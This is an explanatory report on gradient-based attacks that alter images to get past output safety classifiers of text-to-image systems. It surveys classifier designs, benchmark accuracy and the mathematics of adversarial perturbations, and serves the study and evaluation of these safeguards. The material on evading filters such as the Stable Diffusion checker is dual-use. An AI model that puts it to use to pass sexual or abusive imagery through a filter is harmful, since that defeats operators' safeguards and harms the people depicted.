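# Gradient-based attacks on the output safety classifiers of text-to-image systems

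## Where safety classifiers sit in a text-to-image system

A text-to-image system generates a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Examples include Stable Diffusion, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download, and the image generator in OpenAI's ChatGPT. These systems can produce pictures that are illegal or that their operators do not want to show. Many operators therefore add a second model, called an output safety classifier, which checks each finished picture and blocks those it labels unsafe.

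Output safety classifiers make mistakes, as all image classifiers do. Someone with a copy of a classifier can deliberately search for them by using gradients, which engineers also use to train neural networks, to find small changes to an image that would change its label. Researchers call this a gradient-based attack. How much it can achieve depends largely on where the classifier sits in the system and who has access to it.

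### One request, from prompt to picture

A user's prompt usually goes first through a classifier or language model that refuses requests the operator forbids. *InGuard* (2026), a paper from a group at Alibaba, calls the conventional arrangement an "outer guardrail", which consists of a prompt classifier before generation and an image classifier after it. The prompt classifier has to run in real time, so operators tend to pick a small one, which limits its accuracy.

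If the prompt passes, a text encoder converts it into an embedding, a vector that represents its content. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps for Stable Diffusion, the system that most of the research uses. Stable Diffusion's text encoder comes from CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one embedding space so that their similarity can be measured. The diffusion process then starts from random noise, z_T, and removes some of it at each step, guided by the prompt's embedding. At step t, a denoising network predicts the noise in z_t, and the system removes part of it to get z_(t−1), continuing until it reaches z_0. These steps operate on a compressed version of the image, so a decoder D then converts z_0 into pixels: y = D(z_0).

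Many newer generators use flow matching, in which the network predicts a direction from noise towards an image instead of predicting the noise. *OPSD-Erase* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) treats both kinds of generator as one process, a learned update that the system repeats until it produces a picture. The difference hardly matters for the output classifier, since it receives y either way.

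The output classifier then takes y and returns a score or a label, and the user gets either the picture or a refusal. Stable Diffusion ships with a checker of this kind. Such a checker runs only after the system has computed every denoising step, which *InGuard* gives as one of its drawbacks. *InGuard* adds a detector partway through denoising, which saves 50 to 55.6% of the steps on the requests it stops. Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, also monitor the picture while it forms, and steer it away from unsafe content when their monitor detects it. They describe most existing checks as running either before or after generation.

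A large commercial service has more layers than this. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes three checks. First, a language model can block a request before it reaches the generator. A "safety reasoning model" then checks all the input text and images, and later checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

The output check has many unsafe images to catch even when nobody is attacking it. *InGuard* tested five current open-weight generators on prompts derived from real pornographic images. The share of generated images that an automated annotator flagged ranged from 30.5% for FLUX.2-klein to 76.9% for HunyuanImage-2.1.

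### External and internal safeguards

An external safeguard checks prompts or outputs and leaves the generator unchanged. Both the prompt check and the output safety classifier are external. An internal safeguard changes the generator's weights or its generation process to stop it from producing unsafe content, for example by retraining the denoising network so that it no longer draws nudity.

Papers use "internal" and "external" differently, which can mislead readers. Zhang and colleagues use "external" mainly for methods that detect or correct bad prompts. They class guidance as internal. Guidance steers the image away from unsafe content during denoising without changing the weights. Zheng and colleagues class both guidance and filters as external, because anyone who has the weights can run the generator without them. Under the definitions above, guidance is internal because it alters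 the generation process, though Zheng and colleagues are right that it is as easy to remove as a filter. A detector that checks partly generated images and only stops the run, like *InGuard*'s, falls somewhere between internal and external.

What matters more for an attack is who can see or change each part.

| Who | Prompt check | Generator | Output safety classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the generator | Can supply one, but cannot enforce it on people who run released weights | Sees and changes everything before release | Same as for the prompt check |
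| Hosting service | Sees and changes its own | Sees and changes it if it holds the weights; otherwise only sends requests | Sees and changes its own; has less control over one it rents |
| User of a hosted service | Sees only refusals | Sees only pictures | Sees only whether a picture appears, unless the classifier is public |
| Person running open weights at home | Can remove it | Sees and changes everything | Can remove it |

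In the bottom row's setup, a person who runs Stable Diffusion on a home computer has no reason to mislead the checker, because deleting it is easier. The attacks in this report therefore matter only where the user can't remove the checker. Zheng and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue for building safety into the weights. They say filters may help in a hosted setting, but an attacker who has the generator "can simply remove the external module".

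Gradient-based attacks become relevant when a service runs a classifier that outsiders can also obtain. For example, a website might run an open-weight generator on its own servers and screen the results with a publicly available classifier. Its users cannot switch that classifier off, but they can download an identical copy and study it for as long as they like.

### What the attacker knows

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology sorts attackers by what they know about the target (NIST, 2025).

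- **White-box:** the attacker knows all of the target model. Example: a service runs a public classifier unaltered, and the attacker has the same file.
- **Grey-box:** the attacker knows part of it. Example: the attacker knows that a service built its classifier on CLIP, but has never seen the layers that the service trained on top.
- **Black-box:** the attacker gets only the model's answers. Example: the attacker sends requests and notes which ones come back refused.

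NIST defines a white-box attacker more strictly than this. The attacker must also know the training data, so someone who has a classifier's weights but has never seen its training images would count as grey-box. Zhang and colleagues require only full knowledge of the model, including its architecture and parameters. Their looser definition is more useful here because the architecture and weights are enough to compute a gradient.

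An attacker's level of access may also differ between components, such as white-box access to a service's output classifier but black-box access to its prompt check. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical and says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test systems against a worst-case adversary. A high success rate in a white-box test is therefore much stronger evidence about the classifier than about what an ordinary user of the service could do.

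The gradient is a list of numbers that measure how a model's score changes when each input value changes slightly. If the entry for one pixel value is −0.002, raising that value by one unit lowers the "unsafe" score by about 0.002. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model give a wrong answer. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed to any single pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε = 4, a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 116 to 124. Gradient-based attacks suit images because pixel values can change in small steps, whereas a word in a prompt can only be swapped for another word.

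### The two kinds of error

A classifier that labels pictures safe or unsafe can make two kinds of error. A missed detection is unsafe content judged safe, such as a sexual picture of a real person that reaches the user. A false alarm is safe content judged unsafe. For example, the policy in *InGuard*'s test set forbids pictures of the cartoon robot cat Doraemon, but some of the prompts ask for a round blue robot animal that merely resembles the character. Blocking a picture of that animal would be a false alarm.

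Blocking more unsafe images tends to mean refusing more legitimate requests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) covers the image generator that the company released in March 2025. OpenAI built an automated test from thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get around the system's safeguards. With only the blocks on prompts and outputs switched on, the system scored 0.955 for avoiding unsafe output and 0.941 for not refusing legitimate requests. When OpenAI let the chat model refuse requests as well, the first score rose to 0.971 and the second fell to 0.856. An operator could reasonably choose either setup, and would probably choose differently for child abuse material than for cartoon violence.

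Error rates also depend heavily on which cases are counted. OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.5 with prompts written to produce forbidden pictures. With the model OpenAI calls GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, 10.4% of sexual prompts ended in a safe picture, the safeguards blocked 89.1%, and 0.52% ended in an unsafe picture that a user would have seen. For prompts about violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, the figures were 86.9%, 10.2% and 2.86%. Across all prompts, unsafe pictures got through about five times as often for wrongdoing as for sexual content. Most of the wrongdoing prompts, however, ended in safe pictures, which needed no blocking. When safe pictures are excluded from both groups, the rate is about 22% for wrongdoing and about 0.6% for sexual content, a ratio of nearly forty to one.

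OpenAI gives these rates for all its layers combined, so nobody can tell from them how much the output check contributed. OpenAI also cautions that the prompts do not represent everyday traffic. The testers were trying to get the system to produce bad pictures, which is a different test from altering finished pictures to get them past the classifier.

### An unsafe picture that someone wants passed

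An attacker who knows the output classifier f has an existing picture x that breaks the rules, with f(x) = unsafe, and wants to get it passed. The attacker needs a second picture x′ that stays within ε of x at every pixel value, still looks like x to a human viewer, and gets the label f(x′) = safe. NIST calls this an evasion attack. Three questions are then open: whether such an x′ exists for most unsafe pictures, how hard it is to find, and whether it would get anyone past a real service, where users normally supply a prompt and never handle the picture on its way to the filter. Miss rates on ordinary pictures don't answer these questions, because nobody chose those pictures to cause errors.

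Sexual images of real people and of children are the most serious case. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse imagery from the internet, identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026). The charity also helps run a service where British under-18s can report sexual images of themselves. The IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) gives 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. These totals are based on the children's own belief that the images were fake, and include images made with ordinary editing tools. In 268 of the 2026 reports, IWF analysts confirmed that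 the imagery met the legal threshold for child sexual abuse material. The charity warns that such images leave children open to extortion and intimidation.

Among adults, women in public life are frequent targets. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, of whom 46 were women, or about one in six of the women members. "Associated with" is a broad term. The researchers found manipulated sexual images still online for eight members, all women, while 22 members had their names or portraits shown beside links to tools for making such images.

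These counts don't show how many of the pictures were checked by an output classifier. Many probably came from apps and home computers that had none, and nothing in the counts points to gradient-based attacks. They do show the harm a missed detection can cause. Hosted services, where filters do apply, have contributed too. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) describes an "avalanche" of sexualised deepfakes of women and girls on the social network X after its chatbot Grok gained picture editing in late December 2025.

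Lawmakers have targeted both the people who make these images and the AI systems that generate them. England and Wales made it an offence in 2025 to create an intimate image of another person intentionally and without consent, and South Korea punishes the creation of sexual deepfakes with up to seven years in prison (Bailie, 2026, *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly). The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prohibits AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, 2026, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*). Providers may now place an AI system on the EU market only if it has adequate technical safeguards against such material. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, lists safe prompt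 design and abuse detection among these safeguards. A provider that relies on an output safety classifier for abuse detection will need to know how well it resists deliberate attempts to evade it.

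## How output safety classifiers reach a decision

An output safety classifier computes a score s(x) from a picture x, and the service blocks the picture if the score is above a threshold τ. A gradient-based attack uses the score rather than the final decision, because the decision stays the same until the score crosses τ and so doesn't show which pixels matter. Every step from pixels to score must be differentiable, so that anyone with the weights can calculate a gradient. A neural network meets this requirement, but a step that rounds a number or picks one word from a list does not.

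Classifiers differ in where the score comes from and in how much of the calculation their developers trained for the task.

### Similarity to fixed concepts

The checker that came with Stable Diffusion in 2022 contains nothing that anyone trained to recognise unsafe pictures. Its developers did not document it, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out the design from the public code. The finished picture goes to CLIP's image encoder, which returns an embedding of 768 numbers. The filter also holds 17 fixed vectors of the same length, each of them the CLIP embedding of a word or short phrase to do with sex or nudity. Since CLIP embeds pictures and texts in the same space, a nude picture should land fairly near a word for nudity. The filter measures closeness by cosine similarity:

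cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u is the picture's embedding and v is the concept's. The numerator is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖u‖ and ‖v‖ are the lengths of the two vectors. The similarity runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the angle between the vectors. Each of the 17 concepts has its own threshold, between 0.18 and 0.22, and the filter replaces the picture with a black rectangle if its similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's threshold. A similarity of 0.20 corresponds to an angle of about 78 degrees, so the filter can block a picture whose embedding points in quite a different direction from the concept's.

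Three further vectors stand for "special care" concepts, all of them depictions of children. When a picture comes close enough to one of these, the filter applies the 17 sexual concepts more strictly. Boykis, in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, quotes the code. The filter blocks a picture if, for any concept i with threshold tᵢ,

cos(u, vᵢ) − tᵢ + a > 0

where a is normally 0 and becomes 0.01 after a special-care match. (The pseudocode in Rando and colleagues' appendix has these two values swapped, though their main text describes the rule correctly.) Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.195 to a concept whose threshold is 0.20. The sum is −0.005 and the picture passes. If the same picture also matches a special-care concept, the sum becomes 0.005 and the filter blocks it, just as if the threshold had been 0.19. A special-care match on its own blocks nothing.

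People set all of these numbers by hand. According to a comment in the code, raising the value of a strengthens the filter but also blocks more harmless pictures. Boykis got a black rectangle instead of a picture of dolphins. The filter also cannot score violence or gore, because none of its 17 concepts covers them.

CLIP's encoder and the cosine formula are both differentiable, so each of the 17 similarities is too. The code then rounds the results and compares them with zero, which breaks the gradient, but the similarities have already been computed by then and their gradients are still available. The developers published the concept vectors without the corresponding words, to spare users the explicit terms. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 terms exactly by embedding long lists of words and looking for matches. A gradient calculation needs only the vectors, so keeping the words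 secret would not have hindered it.

### Small classifiers on CLIP embeddings

A developer with labelled images can train the vectors on them instead. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes three classifiers that leave CLIP's image encoder unchanged and train only a small part on top of it.

Q16 is the classifier most similar to the Stable Diffusion filter. It compares the image's embedding with two vectors, one for "morally positive" images and one for "morally negative" ones, and picks the nearer. Its developers started with the embeddings of two sentences and adjusted them to fit 2,941 labelled images, so the resulting vectors no longer correspond to particular words.

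MultiHeaded has five linear heads, for sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political images. A linear head multiplies each entry of the embedding by a learned weight, then adds up the results and a constant: s = w · u + b. Its developers needed only 800 labelled images, all AI-generated. The third classifier, from LAION, feeds the embedding into a small neural network and mainly detects nudity and sexual content. LAION, which publishes large collections of images for training AI models, trained the classifier on real-world images and has used it to screen its own collections.

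The learned part can be very small. For their experiments, Qu and colleagues trained a network of the same kind with layers of 768, 384 and 2 units. It has about 296,000 learned numbers, while CLIP has hundreds of millions. Such classifiers therefore take little computation to train, but someone who knows only that a service uses CLIP already knows most of the calculation. The path from pixels to score is differentiable throughout, since the small network adds no rounding or word choice.

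### Detectors trained from scratch

NudeNet uses Xception, an older image-recognition architecture, and no part of CLIP. Its developers trained the whole network on roughly 160,000 automatically labelled images. It has a detector that marks explicit regions within an image and a classifier that labels the image as a whole. Qu and colleagues tested only the classifier.

Here the developers trained every weight for this one task, and only the network's layout and the list of categories are fixed. Such a detector is small and fast, but it was trained only on its own labelled pictures, whereas CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. It is also end-to-end differentiable. NudeNet detects only sexual content, which Q16 does not cover, so researchers often run both and count a picture as unsafe if either flags it.

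### Guard models that take a written policy

All the classifiers described so far have built-in categories. An operator who decides to allow medical nudity, or to forbid pictures of cannabis, has to retrain the classifier or find another. A guard model instead takes the rules as text alongside the picture. LlavaGuard and Google's ShieldGemma 2 are well-known guard models for images.

Most guards of this kind are vision-language models, which work in tokens (words or pieces of words). An image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors, and the policy becomes another series. The language model processes both and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The verdict depends on how probable "unsafe" is compared with "safe". *SingGuard* (2026), from a team at Ant Group, defines the model's confidence in an "unsafe" verdict as

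s = p(unsafe) / (p(safe) + p(unsafe))

If "unsafe" has a probability of 0.60, "safe" has 0.20 and all other tokens share the rest, then s = 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. In SingGuard's fast mode, the model gives its verdict immediately. In its hybrid mode, it does so only if its confidence reaches a set threshold. Otherwise, it writes out a rule-by-rule check of the policy before giving a final answer.

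This difference matters for gradients. When the first token settles the verdict, the path from pixels to s is differentiable, as it is for a classifier on CLIP, though much longer. When the guard writes out its reasoning first, the verdict depends on both the picture and the words of that reasoning. Each word is a discrete choice, so no gradient passes from the pixels through the text to the verdict, although an attacker could still compute one with the reasoning held fixed. This alone does not show that a guard that reasons is harder to mislead.

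A gradient-based attack also depends on access to the classifier's gradients. Qu and colleagues computed gradients for all seven open classifiers in their study, including two built on vision-language models, and used those gradients in attack tests. They had to exclude OpenAI's GPT-4V because outsiders cannot get its gradients.

### Whether guards follow the policy they receive

A classifier that can read a policy may still fail to apply it. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, point out that LlavaGuard has nine fixed categories. An operator can switch a category off or adjust the rules within it, but cannot add a new one. QwenGuard-7B, a model from the LlavaGuard family, did well on LlavaGuard's own benchmark but badly on UnsafeBench. It had also lost some of its general abilities. When they asked it a multiple-choice question about how many cars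 were approaching in a street scene, it replied with a safety assessment of the scene.

Several guards from 2026 try to fix this. Piao and colleagues built SafeGuard-VL in two stages. They first trained a general model to describe the unsafe content of about 100,000 pictures, without safe or unsafe labels. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for giving the right verdict under whichever policy it received. To test it, they made SafeEditBench, in which an image editor turns each unsafe picture into a safe near-copy, for example by replacing a weapon with a camera. The test applies five policies to the same pictures, ranging from one that allows everything to one that forbids even a kiss.

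A model fine-tuned in the ordinary way on the most permissive policy labelled every picture safe under the other four policies. The best version of SafeGuard-VL averaged 0.494 on SafeEditBench, only slightly above the 0.487 of the general model it was built from. These are mostly F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. SafeGuard-VL detects unsafe pictures much better than the general model, but there is little sign that it is much better at following an unfamiliar policy.

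Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, measured policy-following more directly. Their benchmark has 265 images and 2,000 image-policy pairs, and almost every image is allowed under some policies and forbidden under others. To label the pairs, they had three AI models record facts about each image, such as whether it showed nudity or a medical setting. They then took a majority vote and used fixed rules to turn the facts into verdicts. People who judged a sample without seeing these labels reached the same verdict about 89% of the time.

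Song and colleagues then paired policies that require opposite verdicts on the same image, and gave a guard credit only if it got both right. A guard that ignores the policy always gets one of the two wrong and scores zero. GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a guard that writes out its reasoning, had a respectable F1 of 0.592 but got only 3.2% of these pairs right. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a general model, had a higher F1 of 0.610, but its accuracy was 50.9%, about the same as random guessing. It seems to have called nearly everything unsafe.

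PolicyShiftGuard-7B, which the same group trained on matched pairs of this kind, got 72.1% of the pairs right, with an F1 of 0.769. Google's Gemini 3 Flash got 50.6% right, with an F1 of 0.706. Much of PolicyShiftGuard's lead in F1 came from policies similar to those in its training, where its F1 was 0.868. On policies it had never seen, its F1 was 0.670, below Gemini's 0.742, though it still got more of the pairs right than Gemini did. It took about 0.16 seconds per decision, compared with six seconds for Gemini.

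Researchers disagree on whether a guard should reason in writing. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardReasoner-Omni*, trained a guard for text, images, video and audio to reason before giving a verdict. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, reduced moderation to a yes-or-no question for a small model. In *SingGuard*, the slow, reasoning mode followed changing rules 74% of the time, compared with 65% for a general model of the same size, but SingGuard had also had a great deal of extra training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. Song and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by trying both approaches on the same base model, and the version that reasoned had the lower F1, 0.646 against 0.769. Guards that answer directly are also the ones whose score has a simple gradient.

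### Checks that use a description or the prompt

A service can also check text that describes the output. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes this method for video, but it also applies to pictures. OpenAI runs safety models on frames of the finished video, a transcript of its audio and written descriptions of its scenes. A separate reasoning model, which OpenAI trained on its content policies, can also block the video. OpenAI uses a similar model in its image generator.

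OpenAI tested Sora 2's checks with prompts from people who had tried to get forbidden content out of it. Depending on the category, the checks stopped between 95.1% (violence and gore) and 99.7% (self-harm) of unsafe videos and let through between 94.6% and 99.1% of harmless ones. For self-harm, they missed the smallest share of unsafe videos but blocked the largest share of harmless ones, which suggests that OpenAI had set a stricter threshold there. These figures cover all the output checks together, so the contribution of the scene descriptions is unknown.

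Checking a text description of the output changes how pixels affect the verdict. A text classifier is a differentiable network, but its input is made of words, which are discrete. If a captioning model writes the description from the frames, a small change to the pixels affects the text check only if it makes the captioner choose a different word. If the description comes from an earlier stage of generation, changing the finished pixels cannot affect it. OpenAI does not say which method it uses.

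In a joint check, the guard receives the picture together with the prompt that produced it. This helps most with pictures that look innocent. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026; not the GuardReasoner-Omni team) collects AI-generated pictures that are harmful because of what people can do with them, such as forged records or diagrams of dangerous procedures. Meta's guard, Llama Guard 4, caught 14.6% of these when given only the picture and 43.0% when also given the prompt. It raised no false alarms on 200 harmless pictures of the same kinds in either case. The score of a joint check is still differentiable with respect to the pixels, but altering the pixels doesn't change the prompt, so any evidence in the prompt still counts against the picture.

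### Accuracy without an attack in 2024

Qu and colleagues built UnsafeBench to measure how often safety classifiers are right when nobody is trying to mislead them. They searched for 158 unsafe keywords in LAION-5B, a collection of pictures from the web, and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures, mostly from Stable Diffusion. Three of them then labelled the results by hand. After they dropped unclear images, 10,146 remained, of which 4,048 were unsafe. The unsafe images fall into 11 categories from OpenAI's content policy of the time, including sexual content, violence, hate, self-harm and deception.

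The annotators agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Whether a classifier has made an error is therefore sometimes a matter of opinion.

The study reports F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that really are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe pictures that the classifier flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

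F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a set contains 160 unsafe pictures and a classifier flags 100 pictures, 80 of them correctly, its precision is 0.80, its recall is 0.50 and its F1 is about 0.62. F1 doesn't count the safe pictures a classifier correctly passes, so a classifier that flags too much can still score well. A useless program that called all 10,146 pictures unsafe would score 0.57. LLaVA and InstructBLIP, two general vision-language models in the study, scored slightly lower across all categories, at 0.549 and 0.559. GPT-4V scored highest, at 0.709.

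Sexual content, which most of the classifiers cover, gives the fairest comparison between designs:

| Classifier | Design | F1, real-world images | F1, AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion filter | Fixed concepts | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| LAION detector | Small network on CLIP | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| MultiHeaded | Linear heads on CLIP | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| NudeNet | Trained from scratch | 0.650 | 0.596 |
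| InstructBLIP | General vision-language model | 0.796 | 0.757 |
| LLaVA | General vision-language model | 0.674 | 0.866 |
| GPT-4V | General vision-language model | 0.866 | 0.827 |

Five of the seven classifiers did worse on AI-generated images, the kind an output classifier has to judge, than on real-world ones. Qu and colleagues attribute this mainly to training data. The LAION detector and NudeNet were trained on real-world images and often missed nudity in an artistic style or in a grid of several small images. MultiHeaded was trained only on AI-generated images, and it did better on them. Training data doesn't explain every result, since LLaVA also improved. Q16 did worse on violent AI-generated images but better on shocking ones.

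Scores differed more between categories than between designs. Average scores were above 0.75 for sexual and shocking images but below 0.5 for hate, harassment and self-harm. A single score also doesn't show whether a classifier errs more by missing unsafe images or by flagging safe ones. In the hate category, Q16 missed 31% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 17% of the safe ones, while GPT-4V missed 14% and wrongly flagged 43%.

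Qu and colleagues trained a small network on CLIP embeddings of most of UnsafeBench. It scored 0.859 on the rest of UnsafeBench but averaged only 0.752 on five other collections. A version of LLaVA fine-tuned on the same data scored 0.844 on the rest of UnsafeBench and averaged 0.836 on the other collections, so it did much better on unfamiliar pictures. For an operator whose pictures resemble the training data, the small network would do about as well with much less computing.

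### Benchmarks from 2026

Newer guards have raised the best scores on UnsafeBench, but it is hard to tell by how much. Piao and colleagues report 0.722 for SafeGuard-VL over nine of the categories, against 0.473 for ShieldGemma 2 and 0.436 for QwenGuard-7B. On hateful images, SafeGuard-VL scored 0.506, below Q16's 0.533 in the 2024 study. SingGuard's three versions scored between 0.778 and 0.800 overall, but their training data included UnsafeBench's training portion.

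The larger difficulty is that different groups get very different scores for the same guard:

| Guard | F1 in Piao and colleagues | F1 in Song and colleagues | F1 in *SingGuard* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | 0.473 | 0.473 | 0.532 |
| SafeGuard-VL (reinforcement learning only) | 0.624 | 0.624 | 0.691 |
| Llama Guard 4 | – | 0.071 | 0.485 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | – | 0.389 | 0.842 |

Song and colleagues' figures match those of Piao and colleagues exactly, so they are probably not independent measurements. Their GuardReasoner-VL figure is for the 7B version, and the smaller 3B version scored 0.480, still far below 0.842. Differences in the instructions and policy text that each group gave the guards may explain part of the gap. In the 2024 study, changing only the instructions raised GPT-4V's score from 0.61 to 0.71. Operators choosing a guard would do better to test it with their own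 policy and pictures than to rely on a published F1.

The pictures in UnsafeBench are also easier to classify than some that current generators can make. FVH-Bench contains forged records and dangerous diagrams from 11 recent generators, and dedicated guards that saw only the picture missed most of its 500 harmful pictures. LlavaGuard caught 1.6%, ShieldGemma 2 caught 5.6% and Shieldstral, the best of them, caught 44.0%. GPT-5.4, working from a general written policy, caught 62.6%. Zhu and colleagues then replaced the single question with a list of conditions that GPT-5.4 checked one by one, such as whether the picture contains substantive harm and whether its layout supports that harm. This raised the share to 90.8%, again with no false alarms on the 200 harmless pictures. The conditions were written for the same five kinds of harm that the benchmark covers, so the method would probably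 do less well on other kinds. Finding no false alarms among 200 pictures is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. At that rate, a service that makes a million harmless pictures a day would wrongly block 15,000 of them.

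## Why a classifier's gradients reveal its errors

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that a neural network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make the network mislabel them. For every picture they tried, both handwritten digits and photographs, they found a change that a person could hardly see. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples.

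Even when random noise was strong enough to make the digits hard for people to read, the network still classified about half of them correctly. The search found changes about a sixteenth as large that made the network misclassify every digit. It was more effective because it followed gradients instead of making random changes.

### One calculation, two uses

A network's score depends on its weights, θ, and on the picture, x. To train the network, engineers choose a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is high when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. They calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, then adjust the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation calculates this gradient by working backwards from the loss through the layers, multiplying the layers' derivatives together. It can also continue past the first layer to the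 pixels and, with the weights held fixed, calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture.

For a linear classifier, both gradients fit on one line each. Let the score be s = w · x + b, let p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) be the probability that the classifier gives to "unsafe", and take an unsafe picture, so that L = −ln p. Then, for each input i,

∂L/∂wᵢ = −(1 − p) xᵢ

∂L/∂xᵢ = −(1 − p) wᵢ

Training uses the first line and an attack uses the second. The attacker doesn't need to understand what the classifier has learned, and the calculation takes about as much computing as one training step on one picture.

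### The largest loss within a budget

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker's problem in the form that most researchers now use:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here δ is the perturbation. The attacker looks for the picture with the highest classifier loss among all those that differ from x by no more than ε at any pixel value. If x is unsafe and the classifier has only two labels, raising the loss lowers the "unsafe" score, and the attack succeeds once that score drops below the threshold.

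The budget ε is a rough substitute for "looks the same to a person". It allows some changes people would notice and rules out others they would not, such as moving the whole picture one pixel to the left. Mądry and colleagues call for better measures of visual similarity.

Methods for solving the problem differ mainly in how often they calculate the gradient. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a one-step method, which calculates the gradient once and then moves every pixel value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. This gives the exact answer for a linear classifier but only an approximation for others, because their gradient changes as the picture does. Iterative methods make smaller moves, recalculate the gradient after each one, and bring any pixel value that has moved more than ε from its original value back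 within that limit. They take more computation and usually reach a higher loss.

Neither kind of attack is certain to find the worst picture within the budget, so a failed attack is evidence of robustness but not proof. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running a repeated attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The runs ended at many different pictures, but with very similar losses. The researchers concluded that other gradient-based methods would probably not do much better, though they could not rule out a rare, much worse picture that all the runs had missed.

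### A linear classifier with 10,000 inputs

Suppose a classifier has 10,000 inputs, such as the pixels of a 100 × 100 greyscale picture, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a positive score means "unsafe". The attacker may change each input by 0.01, which is about two and a half steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

To lower the score as much as possible, the attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one. Each move takes 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 off the score. That is a tiny amount, but all 10,000 moves work in the same direction:

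10,000 × 0.0001 = 1.0

A picture with a score of 0.8 drops to −0.2 and gets the label "safe".

Now suppose the attacker tosses a coin to decide each move. Each one adds or subtracts 0.0001 with equal probability, so most of them cancel out. The variance of each contribution is 0.0001², and the variances of independent contributions add up, so the variance of the total is 10,000 × 0.0001². The typical shift is the square root of this:

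√10,000 × 0.0001 = 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01

The directed change therefore shifts the score 100 times as far as a typical random one. With n inputs and weights of size m, the directed shift is n × m × ε and the typical random shift is √n × m × ε, so their ratio is √n. To shift the score by 1.0 with random changes, the attacker would have to move each input by 1.0, the whole distance from black to white.

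Goodfellow and colleagues, who first made this argument, expected the directed shift to grow in proportion to n. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, corrected them. Engineers usually give a neuron with more inputs smaller starting weights, of about 1/√n, to keep its output at a steady size. The directed shift then grows only as √n, while the random shift stays the same:

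| Inputs | Size of each weight | Directed shift | Typical random shift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 150,528 (a 224 × 224 colour picture) | 0.0026 | 3.9 | 0.01 | 388 |

### Where real networks depart from this picture

Real weights vary in size, which lowers the ratio somewhat. For example, if the weights of the 10,000-input classifier followed a bell curve, the ratio would be about 80 instead of 100.

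A bigger difference is that a linear classifier has the same weights everywhere, so its gradient always points the same way. Many deep networks are linear only within small regions of the space of possible pictures. There are a vast number of these regions, and the gradient changes at every border. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a picture and its one-step adversarial version lie in different regions, and that the path between them tends to cross more borders than a path in a random direction. Mądry and colleagues found that as the budget grew, the most damaging changes followed the original gradient less closely, and some pointed partly against it.

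Treating the network as linear still predicts a good deal. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues estimated the damage from an attack this way, as ε times the sum of the absolute values in the gradient, and their estimates closely matched the measured damage. The slopes change at the borders, but apparently not enough to make the first gradient useless over short distances. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) derives the factor √n for non-linear classifiers too, provided that the boundary between two labels is nearly flat close to the picture. An attacker limited to a random 1% of the directions in which a picture can change needs a change only about ten times as large as an attacker who can use all of them.

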